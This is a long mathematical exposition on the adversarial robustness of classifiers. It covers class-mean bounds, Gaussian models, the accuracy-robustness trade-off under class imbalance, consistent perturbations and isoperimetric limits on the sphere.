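Robustness to the worst direction lowers accuracy by 0.70 percentage points in every dimension. Probabilistic robustness lowers it by about 0.0016 points at d = 784, and this reduction shrinks roughly as 1/d when the budget ε is fixed. If ε grew in proportion to √d, the effective budget would stay constant and the reduction would not shrink. Neither kind of robustness lowers accuracy when the two classes are equally common, because the best threshold is then zero at every budget.

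The classifier that keeps its accuracy loses protection against perturbations chosen by an attacker. An input at distance 0.1 from its boundary passes the probabilistic test at ε = 1, but an attacker can change the input's class with a perturbation one tenth that size.

### What a noise test can certify

If a classifier is known to be linear, a noise test can measure the distance to its boundary without access to the weights. If 100 of 10,000 noisy copies of an input change class at σ = 0.1, the estimated distance is 0.233, with a standard error of about 0.004. If none of 500 copies changes class, the true rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, so the boundary is at least 2.51σ away. When the noise has equal variance in every direction, the test ranks linear classifiers by the distance from a given input to their boundaries.

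If a classifier is nonlinear, finding no errors under random noise gives no lower bound on the distance from an input to its decision boundary. A wrong class might occupy a tiny ball right beside the input, which random noise in high dimensions would almost never hit. Ford and colleagues describe a photograph of a panda for which 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error of a different class at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem only by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version, so its guarantee does not apply to the original.

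Failures under noise are more informative, because they imply nearby errors for every classifier. If a fraction μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies are errors, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a flat boundary, exactly half do. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, this distance is about 0.23. The original image itself may be farther than this from an error.

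Ford and colleagues found that, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most test images lay close to the linear relation between distance and noise tolerance. Training on noisy images and training on adversarial images both increased distance and noise tolerance on average, but noisy images had more effect on noise tolerance and adversarial images had more effect on distance. This difference could not arise in a linear classifier, because the ratio between distance and noise tolerance is fixed.

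## How the data limit what an accurate linear classifier can withstand

The decision boundary of an accurate linear classifier cannot be far from the inputs on average if the two classes have similar mean inputs. Fawzi and colleagues proved this in 2015 with a bound that holds for every training method.

### The class-mean bound

Suppose the two classes are equally common, b = 0, and every input has length at most M. Let m₊ and m₋ be the mean inputs of classes +1 and −1. Then

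average robustness ≤ ½||m₊ − m₋|| + 2M × error rate.

To prove this, start from the signed distance, which is negative for misclassified inputs. Averaging it over all inputs and correcting for the negative terms gives

average robustness = mean signed distance + 2 × error rate × D_wrong,

where D_wrong is the mean distance of the misclassified inputs. With b = 0, no input is farther than M from the boundary, because |w·x| ≤ ||w|| M. The last term is therefore at most 2M × error rate.

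For the other term, the mean scores of classes +1 and −1 are w·m₊ and w·m₋, since the mean of the dot products is the dot product with the mean. The mean signed distance is then ½w·(m₊ − m₋)/||w||, which is at most ½||m₊ − m₋|| by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It reaches that value when w points in the direction of m₊ − m₋.

This second step needs linearity. If the score is a curved function of the input, its mean over a class is generally not the score of the mean input, so two classes with identical means can still have very different mean scores. The proof also relies on the distance being proportional to the score. For nonlinear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues have to assume instead that the distance is at most a constant times some power of the score.

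When the classes are equally common, an intercept cancels out of the mean signed distance. But with an intercept, a misclassified input can be up to 2M from the boundary, assuming |b| ≤ M||w||, which excludes boundaries that miss the data. The error term therefore doubles to 4M × error rate. For a classifier with no errors, the bound is half the distance between the class means, with or without an intercept.

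For images scaled to length one, that half-distance was 0.14 for the digits 4 and 5 and 0.06 for airplanes and automobiles. A linear classifier that makes no errors on the digits therefore has an average robustness of at most 0.14, although the average image is 0.72 from the nearest image of the other digit.

### Vertical and horizontal lines

The line images from the previous section also show that a linear classifier can miss the direction of a line. Each √d × √d image contains one line of pixels with value 1 on a background of 0, vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1. A small number a is then added to every pixel in class +1 and subtracted from every pixel in class −1. People would tell the classes apart by the direction of the line, but the overall brightness also separates them.

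A linear classifier can use only the brightness. Over all positions of the line, each pixel averages 1/√d + a in class +1 and 1/√d − a in class −1. The class means differ by 2a in each of d pixels, so they are 2a√d apart, and no error-free linear classifier can have an average robustness above a√d. The classifier

f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d − 1

reaches this limit. Its weight vector has length one, and its score is a√d for every image in class +1 and −a√d for every image in class −1. If a = 0, the class means coincide and no linear classifier separates the classes.

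At d = 4 the images have two rows and two columns. Number the pixels down the left column and then down the right, so that a vertical line on the left gives (1 + a, 1 + a, a, a). Fawzi and colleagues use a quadratic classifier that factors into

f(x) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

Each factor compares two diagonally opposite pixels, so adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the score. The score is 1 for both vertical lines and −1 for both horizontal ones. To bring it to zero, a perturbation has to make one of the factors zero. The smallest perturbation that does this moves two pixels by ½ each in opposite directions and has length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, whatever a is. With a = 0.05, the best error-free linear classifier has an average robustness of 0.1, about one seventh of that.

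The quadratic classifier is also nearly as robust as an error-free classifier can be. The distance between any vertical image and any horizontal one is √(2 + 16a²), which is 1.428 when a = 0.05. An error-free classifier must change its output somewhere on the line between two such images, so their distances to its boundary add up to at most 1.428. The average robustness of any error-free classifier is therefore at most 0.714.

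### Where the bound is loose

The bound applies to an average, so a classifier can reach it and still have many inputs close to its boundary.

The error term exists only because average robustness counts a misclassified input far from the boundary as robust. The mean signed distance is at most ½||m₊ − m₋|| at any error rate. The margin is the smallest signed distance, so the same bound applies to it. The error term halves if misclassified inputs count as zero, as in the definition used by Szegedy and colleagues.

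With b = 0, the average robustness can never exceed M, so for the digits, where M = 1, the bound is uninformative at error rates above 43%. It is already loose at the error rates that Fawzi and colleagues measured. Their linear classifier got 4.8% of the digit training images wrong, so the bound for classifiers with an intercept is 0.14 + 4 × 0.048 = 0.33, four times the measured average robustness of 0.08. For the vehicles, the training error was 14.5%, which gives a bound of 0.64, and the measured robustness was 0.04.

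Most of this slack comes from assuming that every misclassified input is as far from the boundary as possible. If misclassified images are no farther from the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, the exact formula gives an upper limit on average robustness of about 0.155 for the digits and 0.085 for the vehicles (arithmetic). This assumption is plausible, but the paper does not report the distances needed to check it.

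### Two normal classes

To predict robust error, one needs the spread of each class as well as its mean. Suppose the classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and let b = 0. The signed distance y w·x/||w|| is then normal with mean w·μ/||w|| and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw)/||w||. Robust error is the probability that it is at most ε:

robust error = Φ((ε||w|| − w·μ) / √(wᵀΣw)).

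Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary error rate. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) also gives the formula for other measures of perturbation size, with a different norm of w multiplying ε.

If every direction has the same standard deviation σ, and w makes an angle θ with μ, the formula becomes

Φ((ε − ||μ|| cos θ)/σ).

The robust error is smallest at θ = 0 for every ε, so the most accurate direction is also the most robust. With ||μ|| = 2 and σ = 1, the classifier at θ = 0 has an error of 2.3% and a robust error of 15.9% at ε = 1.

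Even when accuracy and robustness don't trade off, robustness requires classes that are farther apart than accuracy alone does. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, compare the perturbation with the noise in the data, which has a typical length of σ√d. At d = 784 this is 28σ, so a perturbation one tenth as long is 2.8σ. If ||μ|| = 3σ, the best classifier has an error of 0.13%, but its robust error against perturbations of that length is 42%. Reducing the robust error to 0.13% would require ||μ|| = 5.8σ (arithmetic).

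Once ε reaches ||μ||, an attacker can shift both classes until their distributions coincide, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) puts the best robust error at one half from that point on. It also notes that for larger ε the usual midpoint boundary does worse than always predicting the same class. With ||μ|| = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 2.5, for example, the midpoint boundary has a robust error of 69%.

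### Features with different variances

The most accurate and most robust directions can differ when some features vary more than others. Let μ = (1, 0.2), and let the features be uncorrelated with variances 1 and 0.01. The class means differ five times as much in the first feature, but the second separates the classes twice as well because its standard deviation is only 0.1.

The most accurate direction is Σ⁻¹μ, which divides each coordinate of μ by its variance and gives (1, 20). Dan and colleagues print this classifier with w = μ, which is right only when the variances are equal. Here, w = μ would have an error of 14.9%. The table gives the error and the robust error at ε = 0.3 for several directions, calculated from the formula.

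| Direction w | Error | Robust error at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| (1, 0.84) | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| (1, 2) | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| (1, 5) | 3.7% | 33.7% |
| (1, 20) | 1.3% | 67% |

The direction (1, 20) relies almost entirely on the second feature. Its boundary is only 0.25 from each class mean, so a perturbation of length 0.3 is enough to move more than half of the inputs across it. The direction (1, 0), which ignores the second feature, lowers the robust error to 24.2% but raises the ordinary error to 15.9%. Both (1, 0.84) and (1, 2) have lower ordinary and robust errors than (1, 0). For (1, 2), the ordinary error is below 9% and the robust error is slightly below 24.2%.

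Dan and colleagues give a way to find the most robust direction, simplifying a result of Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Suppose an attacker adds the same vector −z to every input in class +1 and z to every input in class −1, with ||z|| ≤ ε. The means move to ±(μ − z). The attacker chooses z to make the shifted classes as hard to separate as possible, which means minimising

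(μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z).

The best classifier for the shifted classes has w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and its error is Φ(−√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))). In the example, z = (0.229, 0.193) moves the means to ±(0.771, 0.0065). The attack removes 97% of the difference between the means in the second feature and 23% in the first. The best classifier then has direction (1, 0.84) and an error of 22.0% on the shifted data.

No classifier, linear or not, can have a robust error below 22.0%, because the attacker can use this shift against any of them. The linear classifier achieves 22.0% because z is parallel to its w, so the shift is also the worst attack on it. The lowest ordinary error for these classes is 1.3%, and the classifier that achieves it is also linear, with a robust error of 67% (see the table). The conflict between low ordinary error and low robust error therefore comes from the data, and a neural network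 could not remove it. The theorem does not establish whether a nonlinear classifier could offer better compromises between the two extremes.

The conflict also depends on how one measures perturbations. Bhagoji and colleagues show that it disappears if the measure matches the data's covariance. In the example, this means measuring each feature's change in units of its own standard deviation. With a budget of 0.3 in these units, (1, 20) is the best direction for both aims, with a robust error of Φ(0.3 − √5) = 2.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) similarly attributes non-robust features, which are useful for prediction but easy for an attacker to change, to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data. With ordinary L2 distance, there is no conflict if μ points along a principal axis of the data, since Σ⁻¹μ and μ then have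 the same direction.

These limits apply even when μ and Σ are known exactly. When Dan and colleagues estimate the classifier from n training inputs, its robust error exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to d/n. More data can remove this excess, but it cannot bring the robust error in the example below 22.0%.

### Unequal class sizes

The two-class model in the previous section showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict when one class is more common than the other, even if all directions have the same variance. More generally, let σ = 1, let π be the share of class +1, and put w along μ with the boundary at distance t from the midpoint, on the side of class +1. An attacker can bring each class ε closer to the boundary, so the robust error is

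πΦ(t + ε − ||μ||) + (1 − π)Φ(−t + ε − ||μ||).

For ε < ||μ||, setting the derivative to zero gives the best threshold:

t = ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(||μ|| − ε)).

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives this threshold and plots a case with ||μ|| = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. In that case, the best threshold is 0.69 for accuracy and 1.39 for robustness. The error rates below are calculated from the formula.

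| Classifier | Error | Robust error | Error in class +1 | Error in class −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% | 4.5% |
| t = 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% | 0.9% |
| Always −1 | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

The more robust threshold protects the common class by moving the boundary farther into the rare one, and it misclassifies 65% of the rare class before any attack. At this budget, the most accurate classifier has a higher robust error than one that always outputs −1. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) proves that the sign of the intercept shows which class has the higher error, with or without an attack. It proposes training with a different budget for each class to balance the two errors.

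Dobriban and colleagues also prove that no nonlinear classifier can avoid this trade-off. They start with the region where an arbitrary classifier outputs −1 and replace it with a half-space perpendicular to μ that has the same probability under class +1. Among all regions with that probability, a half-space gains the least probability when every point within ε of it is added. They replace the region where the classifier outputs +1 in the same way, but keep its probability under class −1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. If they overlap, shrinking them until they meet at a single boundary can only reduce the errors. The resulting linear classifier has error and robust error no higher than those of the original.

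*A Fundamental Accuracy--Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) summarises this work as showing that the trade-off gets worse as the imbalance grows. The two thresholds move farther apart, but the loss of accuracy does not keep growing. In the example, choosing the robust threshold raises the ordinary error by 0.5 percentage points at π = 0.4, 2.5 at π = 0.2 and 0.8 at π = 0.05 (arithmetic). The loss is small when one class is very rare because always choosing the common class is then nearly optimal for both ordinary and robust accuracy.

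If two classes have unequal sizes and the features have unequal variances, the class imbalance changes the best classifier's intercept but not its direction. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves this for attackers who can change every coordinate by up to ε. The intercept is ½ln(π/(1 − π)) when w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z). The shifting argument above gives the same result for L2 perturbations. With three classes, imbalance can have a larger effect. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, the class means are at −μ, 0 and μ on a line, and the middle class has 30% of the inputs while the others have 35% each. A classifier that never outputs the middle class is then more robust than the most accurate one.

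### Data or linear form

When the classes are normally distributed with a shared covariance, a linear classifier achieves the lowest possible robust error, so the limit comes from the data. For the line images, the limit comes from using a linear classifier, since a quadratic one makes no errors and is about seven times as robust. To find out which is true of a real dataset, we need a limit that holds for every classifier.

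Bhagoji and colleagues obtain such a limit by pairing inputs from opposite classes. If two inputs with different labels are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the same point, and any classifier gets at least one wrong. The lowest possible robust error on a sample is therefore the largest number of such pairs, with no input used twice, divided by the number of inputs. If 2,000 images of each class form at most 300 such pairs, the minimum is 300/4,000 = 7.5%.

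They calculated this minimum for two classes from each of three image datasets and compared it with the robust error of networks trained on attacked images. The networks' error was above the minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10, so the data in these samples do not explain all of the networks' errors. But the minimum for a sample is on average lower than the minimum for the full distribution, because a larger sample would contain more close pairs.

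For the digits 4 and 5, the class-mean limit arises because the classifier is linear. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training image, so it makes no errors on the training images. Its output on each of them stays the same under any perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest image of the other class. Its average robustness is therefore at least 0.72/2 = 0.36, while that of an error-free linear classifier cannot exceed 0.14. For the vehicles, the corresponding figures work out to 0.195 and 0.06. These comparisons cover only the training images, and a nearest-neighbour classifier may make many more errors on new ones.

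A more flexible classifier is not always more robust. On the vehicles, Fawzi and colleagues measured a slightly smaller average distance for the quadratic classifier than for the linear one, although the quadratic classifier made fewer errors. Their class-based limit for error-free quadratic classifiers does not explain this result, because it is 0.87 on the vehicles, far above the measured distance. A support vector machine with a narrow radial basis function kernel did better, with no training errors and an average distance of 0.32 on the digits and 0.06 on the vehicles. The true distances for the nonlinear classifiers may be smaller, because the search for the smallest perturbation can miss it when the boundary is curved.

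## Deciding whether a changed output is a mistake

A perturbation that moves an input across the classifier's boundary may also change the input's true class. If someone alters a handwritten 4 until it really is a 5, a classifier that switches its output to 5 is right. The distance to the boundary does not reflect whether the true class has changed, and robust error counts the new output as wrong because it differs from the original label.

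### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions of an adversarial example by what the output at the perturbed point x′ has to differ from:

- Prediction change: the output at the original point x.
- Corrupted instance: the true label of x.
- Error region: the true label of x′.

Average robustness, as Fawzi and colleagues define it, uses prediction change, and robust error uses the corrupted-instance definition.

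An example with one point and two lines shows the difference between a changed output and a mistake. Suppose the true label is the sign of w\*·x with w\* = (0, 1), so it depends only on whether x₂ is positive, and the classifier uses w = (0.6, 0.8) with no intercept. Both vectors have length one, and the angle between them is 36.9°. Both rules assign the input (1, 0.5) to class +1. Its distance is 1 from the classifier's boundary and 0.5 from the true boundary.

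The smallest perturbation that changes the output moves this input to (0.4, −0.3). The true label there is −1, so the new output is correct. An attacker who wants a mistake can instead lower x₂ by slightly more than 0.5. The true label then becomes −1, but the classifier's score is still about 0.6, so its output stays +1.

| Definition | Distance from (1, 0.5) | Distance from (1, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
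| Prediction change | 1 | 0.4 |
| Corrupted instance | 1 | 0 |
| Error region | 0.5 | 0 |

The classifier mislabels the second input when it is unperturbed. A perturbation of length 0.4 corrects the label, but this change is adversarial under the prediction-change definition.

For a correctly classified input, the error-region distance is the smaller of the distances to the classifier's boundary and the true boundary, because crossing only one of them makes the classifier and the true rule disagree. If the boundaries coincide, there are no errors and the distance is infinite. But if the classifier is off by even a millionth of a degree, its error-region distances are almost the same as its prediction-change distances, so the measure jumps from finite to infinite when the classifier becomes perfect.

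Diochnos and colleagues found a similar pattern for rules that output 1 when every bit on a list is 1. They used uniformly random bit strings as inputs and measured distance by the number of flipped bits. If a learned rule lists 20 bits and the true rule only 2, changing the prediction takes 10 flips on average, but reaching an error takes at most 3 on average. They recommend the error-region definition in general. It agrees with the corrupted-instance definition when small perturbations never change the true label. All three definitions, including prediction change, agree if the classifier is also right about every original input. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) applies the same taxonomy to quantum states as well as ordinary data.

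### Consistent perturbations

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) defines a perturbation r as consistent if it changes the classifier's output but leaves the true score unchanged. When the true score is w\*·x, r must be orthogonal to w\* (w\*·r = 0).

The perturbations orthogonal to w\* form a subspace, so the earlier formula for an attacker limited to a subspace applies. For a homogeneous classifier, the shortest consistent perturbation has length |w·x| / ||w⊥||, where w⊥ is the part of w orthogonal to w\*. A consistent perturbation of length at most ε therefore exists exactly when

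ε||w⊥|| ≥ |w·x|.

If w and w\* meet at angle θ, then ||w⊥|| = ||w|| sin θ, and the required length is

D / sin θ,

where D is the ordinary distance to the boundary. The perturbation that achieves it is −(w·x) w⊥ / ||w⊥||². In the example, w⊥ = (0.6, 0) and sin θ = 0.6, so the input (1, 0.5) has to move 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. It lands at (−0.67, 0.5), where the classifier's score is zero and the true score is still 0.5. (If the classifier has an intercept, f(x) replaces w·x.)

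As the classifier's direction approaches the true one, the minimum length of a consistent perturbation grows without limit. A perfect classifier is the limiting case and has no consistent perturbations.

### From error rate to angle on the sphere

For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, the error rate of a homogeneous classifier determines θ. Both rules depend only on the projection of x onto the plane that contains w and w\*, and the direction of that projection is uniform on a circle. The rules disagree on two arcs of angle θ each, out of a full turn of 2π, so

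error rate = θ/π.

At an error rate of 1%, θ is 1.8° and 1/sin θ is 31.8, so a consistent perturbation must be about 32 times as long as the ordinary one. At d = 784, the average distance to the boundary is 0.0285, so consistent perturbations have an average length of 0.91, almost the length of the input. A random perturbation 32 times as long as the distance to the boundary would change the output about 19% of the time, but it would usually change the true score too.

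If the perturbed input must also stay on the sphere, some inputs have no consistent perturbation. If the true boundary is the equator, keeping the true score means staying at the same latitude. The classifier's boundary is a great circle tilted by θ, so it never gets more than θ from the equator. At d = 784 and an error rate of 1%, θ is 1.8°, and about 38% of inputs lie farther than that from the equator and so have no consistent perturbation (arithmetic).

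The angle no longer determines the error rate when some features vary much more than others. Suppose two independent normal features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the true vector is (1, 0), and the classifier uses (1, 1). The angle between the vectors is 45°, which would mean an error rate of 25% on the sphere. Here the error rate is only 0.32%, because the second feature rarely affects the sign of the score. Yet a consistent perturbation is only 1.41 times as long as the ordinary one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes how tilting the boundary in this way can produce adversarial examples of any strength without hurting classification performance.

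### How many inputs are affected

For normally distributed inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, the score w·x is normal with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). The condition above then gives the probability that an input has a consistent perturbation of length at most ε:

2Φ(ε||w⊥|| / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

If every coordinate has variance 1/d, so that inputs have length close to one, the probability becomes 2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1. For a fixed budget ε and angle θ, it approaches 1 as the dimension d grows.

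Vilucchio and colleagues define consistent robust error as the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, either as given or after a consistent perturbation within the budget. Such a perturbation can lower the signed distance by at most ε sin θ, so the consistent robust error at budget ε equals the ordinary robust error at budget ε sin θ. They also prove that, for normally distributed inputs with noiseless labels, the consistent robust error at budget ε is at least sin θ times the ordinary robust error at the same budget.

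These are the values for d = 784 and ε = 0.1, with variance 1/d in every coordinate (arithmetic):

| Error rate | Angle θ | Consistent length ÷ ordinary distance | Robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45° | 1.41 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 18° | 3.24 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 1.8° | 31.8 | 99.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.18° | 318 | 99.5% | 0.7% |

Ordinary robust error is nearly the same for these four classifiers, because this budget is large enough to move nearly every input to the boundary. Consistent robust error falls almost in proportion to the error rate once the classifier is accurate.

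### Keeping the label instead of the score

The low figures in the last column depend on a strict rule that allows only perturbations that keep the true score. These all keep the true label, but other perturbations can change the score without changing the label, as when x₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example. Consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations, as Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge, and ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

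With two hyperplanes one can calculate the label-preserving distance exactly. Let D\* be the distance from a correctly classified input to the true boundary. The ordinary perturbation moves the input D cos θ toward the true boundary. If this is less than D\*, the true label survives and the label-preserving distance is D. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the simpler sufficient condition that D\* exceeds D. Otherwise, for θ below 90°, the nearest suitable point is where the two boundaries cross, at distance

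√(D² + D\*² − 2DD\* cos θ) / sin θ.

For (1, 0.5), D cos θ is 0.8 and D\* is 0.5, so the second case applies and the distance is 1.12. The ordinary distance is 1, and the consistent distance is 1.67.

The lower bound can be extremely loose. For the classifier with 1% error in the table, the label-preserving robust error calculated from the formula is 98.8%, compared with a consistent robust error of 7.0%. For about half of inputs, the ordinary perturbation already keeps the true label. Most of the others are close enough to where the boundaries cross that a different perturbation can change the classifier's output and keep the true label. Nearly all these perturbed inputs end up in a thin wedge between the two boundaries, where the true score is close to zero and a person might hesitate over the label. In regression the two rules are the same, because the label is the score, and *The Fourth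 Quadrant* (2026) uses exactly the orthogonal perturbations in that setting.

A compromise is to let the attacker change the true score a little. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest this as future work, and for a linear truth Shi and Ding had already analysed it in 2019. They allow a perturbation of total length ε to move at most δ along the true direction. The most it can move an input toward the classifier's boundary is then

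β cos θ + √(ε² − β²) sin θ, where β is the smaller of δ and ε cos θ.

Setting δ = 0 gives ε sin θ, the consistent case, and a large δ gives ε, the ordinary one.

One of their examples has two equally common, normally distributed classes in 361 dimensions. Each class mean is a distance of 4 from the midpoint between them, and the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The budgets are ε = 5.7 and δ = 1.2. The table shows the error rates their formulas give for a boundary through the midpoint.

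| Angle to the true direction | Error | Robust error | Robust error with the cap δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.003% | 95.5% | 0.26% |
| 10° | 0.004% | 96.1% | 3.7% |
| 30° | 0.027% | 98.7% | 64% |

When the budget ε grows in proportion to √d, no linear classifier can do well by the ordinary measure. With the cap, the angle θ matters a great deal, although it hardly affects accuracy. Shi and Ding show that θ has to shrink faster than 1/√d for the capped error to approach its minimum.

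### More data and more parameters

More training data reduces θ, so it should help more against consistent perturbations than against ordinary ones. Vilucchio and colleagues confirmed this for normally distributed inputs labelled without noise by a true linear classifier, in the limit where the number of training inputs n and the dimension d grow at a fixed ratio. With tuned regularisation, ordinary and consistent robust error started at the same value and fell as n/d rose, but the consistent error fell faster. Simulations at d = 500 matched these results.

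In this setting, consistent perturbations remain at every finite n/d when the true weights can take any value, because even the best possible estimator's error rate falls only in proportion to d/n. By the θ/π formula, ten times as much data therefore makes the shortest consistent perturbation about ten times as long relative to the ordinary distance. If the true weights are sparse or take only a few values, a finite ratio n/d can be enough to recover them exactly.

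The effect of adding parameters is less clear. In a second model, the true label depends on d hidden variables, the classifier sees p noisy features computed from them, and the attacker perturbs the hidden variables. Vilucchio and colleagues tuned the classifier's training, including training against perturbations, and increased p relative to n. Over the range they computed, consistent robust error fell, but the part from inputs the classifier originally got right, called the consistent boundary error, stayed about level or rose slightly. A neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units showed the same opposing trends with d = 1,000 and p between 1,000 and 16,000. Its consistent robust error fell because its accuracy on unperturbed inputs improved.

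When p/n grows without limit at fixed n/d, both trends reverse, with consistent robust error rising and the boundary error falling. Consistent robust error is the ordinary error rate plus the boundary error, so the ordinary error rate must be rising. The classifier's correlation with the truth shrinks toward zero in this limit, so its error rate approaches 50%. This leaves fewer correct outputs for an attacker to change, which means the lower boundary error isn't a sign of robustness.

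### When the true boundary is unknown

Real datasets have labels but no w\*, so for their tests on images, Vilucchio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on transformed images of the digits 0 and 1 to serve as the ground truth. They relabeled the data with it and measured a second classifier against it. The boundary error again rose with the number of parameters, while consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. This tests the theory on realistic inputs, but a perturbation that is consistent for the first classifier might not look harmless to a person.

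People can also judge the perturbed inputs directly. Shi and Ding found a perturbation of length 2.34 that made a neural network misclassify an image of the digit 1. They then drew a change of length about 2.3 by hand that would stop a person from reading the image as a 1. A classifier that is robust at 2.34 would have to call both images a 1, and it would be wrong about the second. Such comparisons can show that a perturbation budget is too large before anyone reports robust error for it.

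If the inputs are close to uniform on the sphere and the true boundary is a hyperplane through the origin, the test error determines the angle between the learned and true boundaries, even if the direction of w\* is unknown. An error rate of 1% implies an angle of 1.8° and a factor of 32. The error rate also limits robustness under the error-region definition. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound on the average distance to the nearest error that holds for every model on its synthetic dataset.

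Another option is to use the difference between the class means in place of w\*. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* measures the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier and the one that picks the nearest class mean. Using the difference between the means is sensible when the classes vary equally in all directions. However, in the earlier example with means ±(1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01, the most accurate direction is (1, 20). This is 76° from the difference between the means, so the most accurate classifier would count as severely tilted.

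Knowing something about the form of w\* can help even when its direction is unknown. Shi and Ding trained a linear support vector machine on data in which the class averages differed in only one of 361 pixels. They kept its ten largest weights and set the rest to zero, which brought the error under capped perturbations close to the best possible. When they spread the same difference evenly over all the pixels, the method failed because the true weights were no longer sparse.

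## What the sphere's geometry implies for every classifier

When inputs are uniform on the sphere and each class gets half of it, no classifier can keep inputs farther from its decision boundary than a homogeneous linear one does. This holds even for neural networks, which can draw boundaries of almost any shape. The result follows from the isoperimetric inequality, which gives a lower bound on how much a region grows when it is expanded by a given distance.

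### The isoperimetric inequality

The ε-neighbourhood of a region on the sphere is the set of all points within angular distance ε of it. By the isoperimetric inequality, a spherical cap has the smallest ε-neighbourhood of all regions of equal area, for every ε. Shafahi and colleagues credit this version to Paul Lévy and use it without proof.

On an ordinary sphere (d = 3), the northern half is a cap. Its neighbourhood at ε = 0.1 extends slightly past the equator and covers 55.0% of the sphere. The belt between latitudes 30° south and 30° north also covers half the sphere, but its neighbourhood covers 58.4% because it extends past both of the belt's edges (both percentages calculated here).

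Take any classifier that assigns half of the sphere to each class. An attacker with budget ε can change the output for an input in class +1 exactly when the input lies in the ε-neighbourhood of the class −1 region. These inputs make up at least H − ½ of the sphere, where H is the share of the sphere covered by the ε-neighbourhood of a half-sphere. The same holds for class −1, so the attacker can change the output for at least 2H − 1 of all inputs. For a homogeneous linear classifier, the share is exactly 2H − 1, because both of its regions are half-spheres.

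At d = 784 and ε = 0.01, an attacker can change the output of a linear classifier that splits the sphere into equal halves for 22% of inputs. A classifier that outputs +1 when |w·x| is below 0.0241 also splits the sphere equally, but an attacker can change its output for about 35% of inputs (arithmetic). Among classifiers with this equal split, the linear one is the least vulnerable at every budget, so it also has the largest average distance to the boundary. A more flexible classifier can be more accurate if the true classes are not half-spheres, but its outputs cannot be harder to change.

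The condition of equal halves matters because a classifier that always gives the same output has no boundary. Uniformity also matters. On the line images, which are far from uniform, a quadratic classifier was much more robust than any error-free linear one.

### Shafahi's theorem

To use the inequality one needs the size of a half-sphere's neighbourhood. The part it leaves out is a cap where w·x is above sin ε, and one of the earlier bounds on cap areas puts its share at no more than ½(cos ε)^(d−1). Since cos ε is at most e^(−ε²/2), this is at most ½e^(−(d−1)ε²/2). Shafahi and colleagues use a slightly weaker result, in which the neighbourhood covers at least

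1 − √(π/8) e^(−(d−1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. The constant √(π/8) is about 0.627. At d = 784 and ε = 0.1, this guarantees that at least 98.7% of the sphere lies within ε of any given half. For a half-sphere the exact share is about 99.7%.

Real classes are not spread evenly over the sphere, so the theorem includes a factor V for how tightly a class is packed. V is the highest density of the class divided by the density of the uniform distribution. A class spread evenly over a fraction a of the sphere has V = 1/a, so a class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V = 1.

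Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of the sphere. The theorem states that a random input from this class is either misclassified or within angular distance ε of a point with a different output, with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(d−1)ε²/2).

For the proof, let R be the region assigned to the class. The complement of R covers at least half the sphere, so its ε-neighbourhood is at least as large as that of a half-sphere. An input is safe only if it lies outside this neighbourhood, which leaves at most √(π/8) e^(−(d−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. The density of the class is at most V times the uniform density everywhere, so the probability of drawing a safe input is at most V times this fraction.

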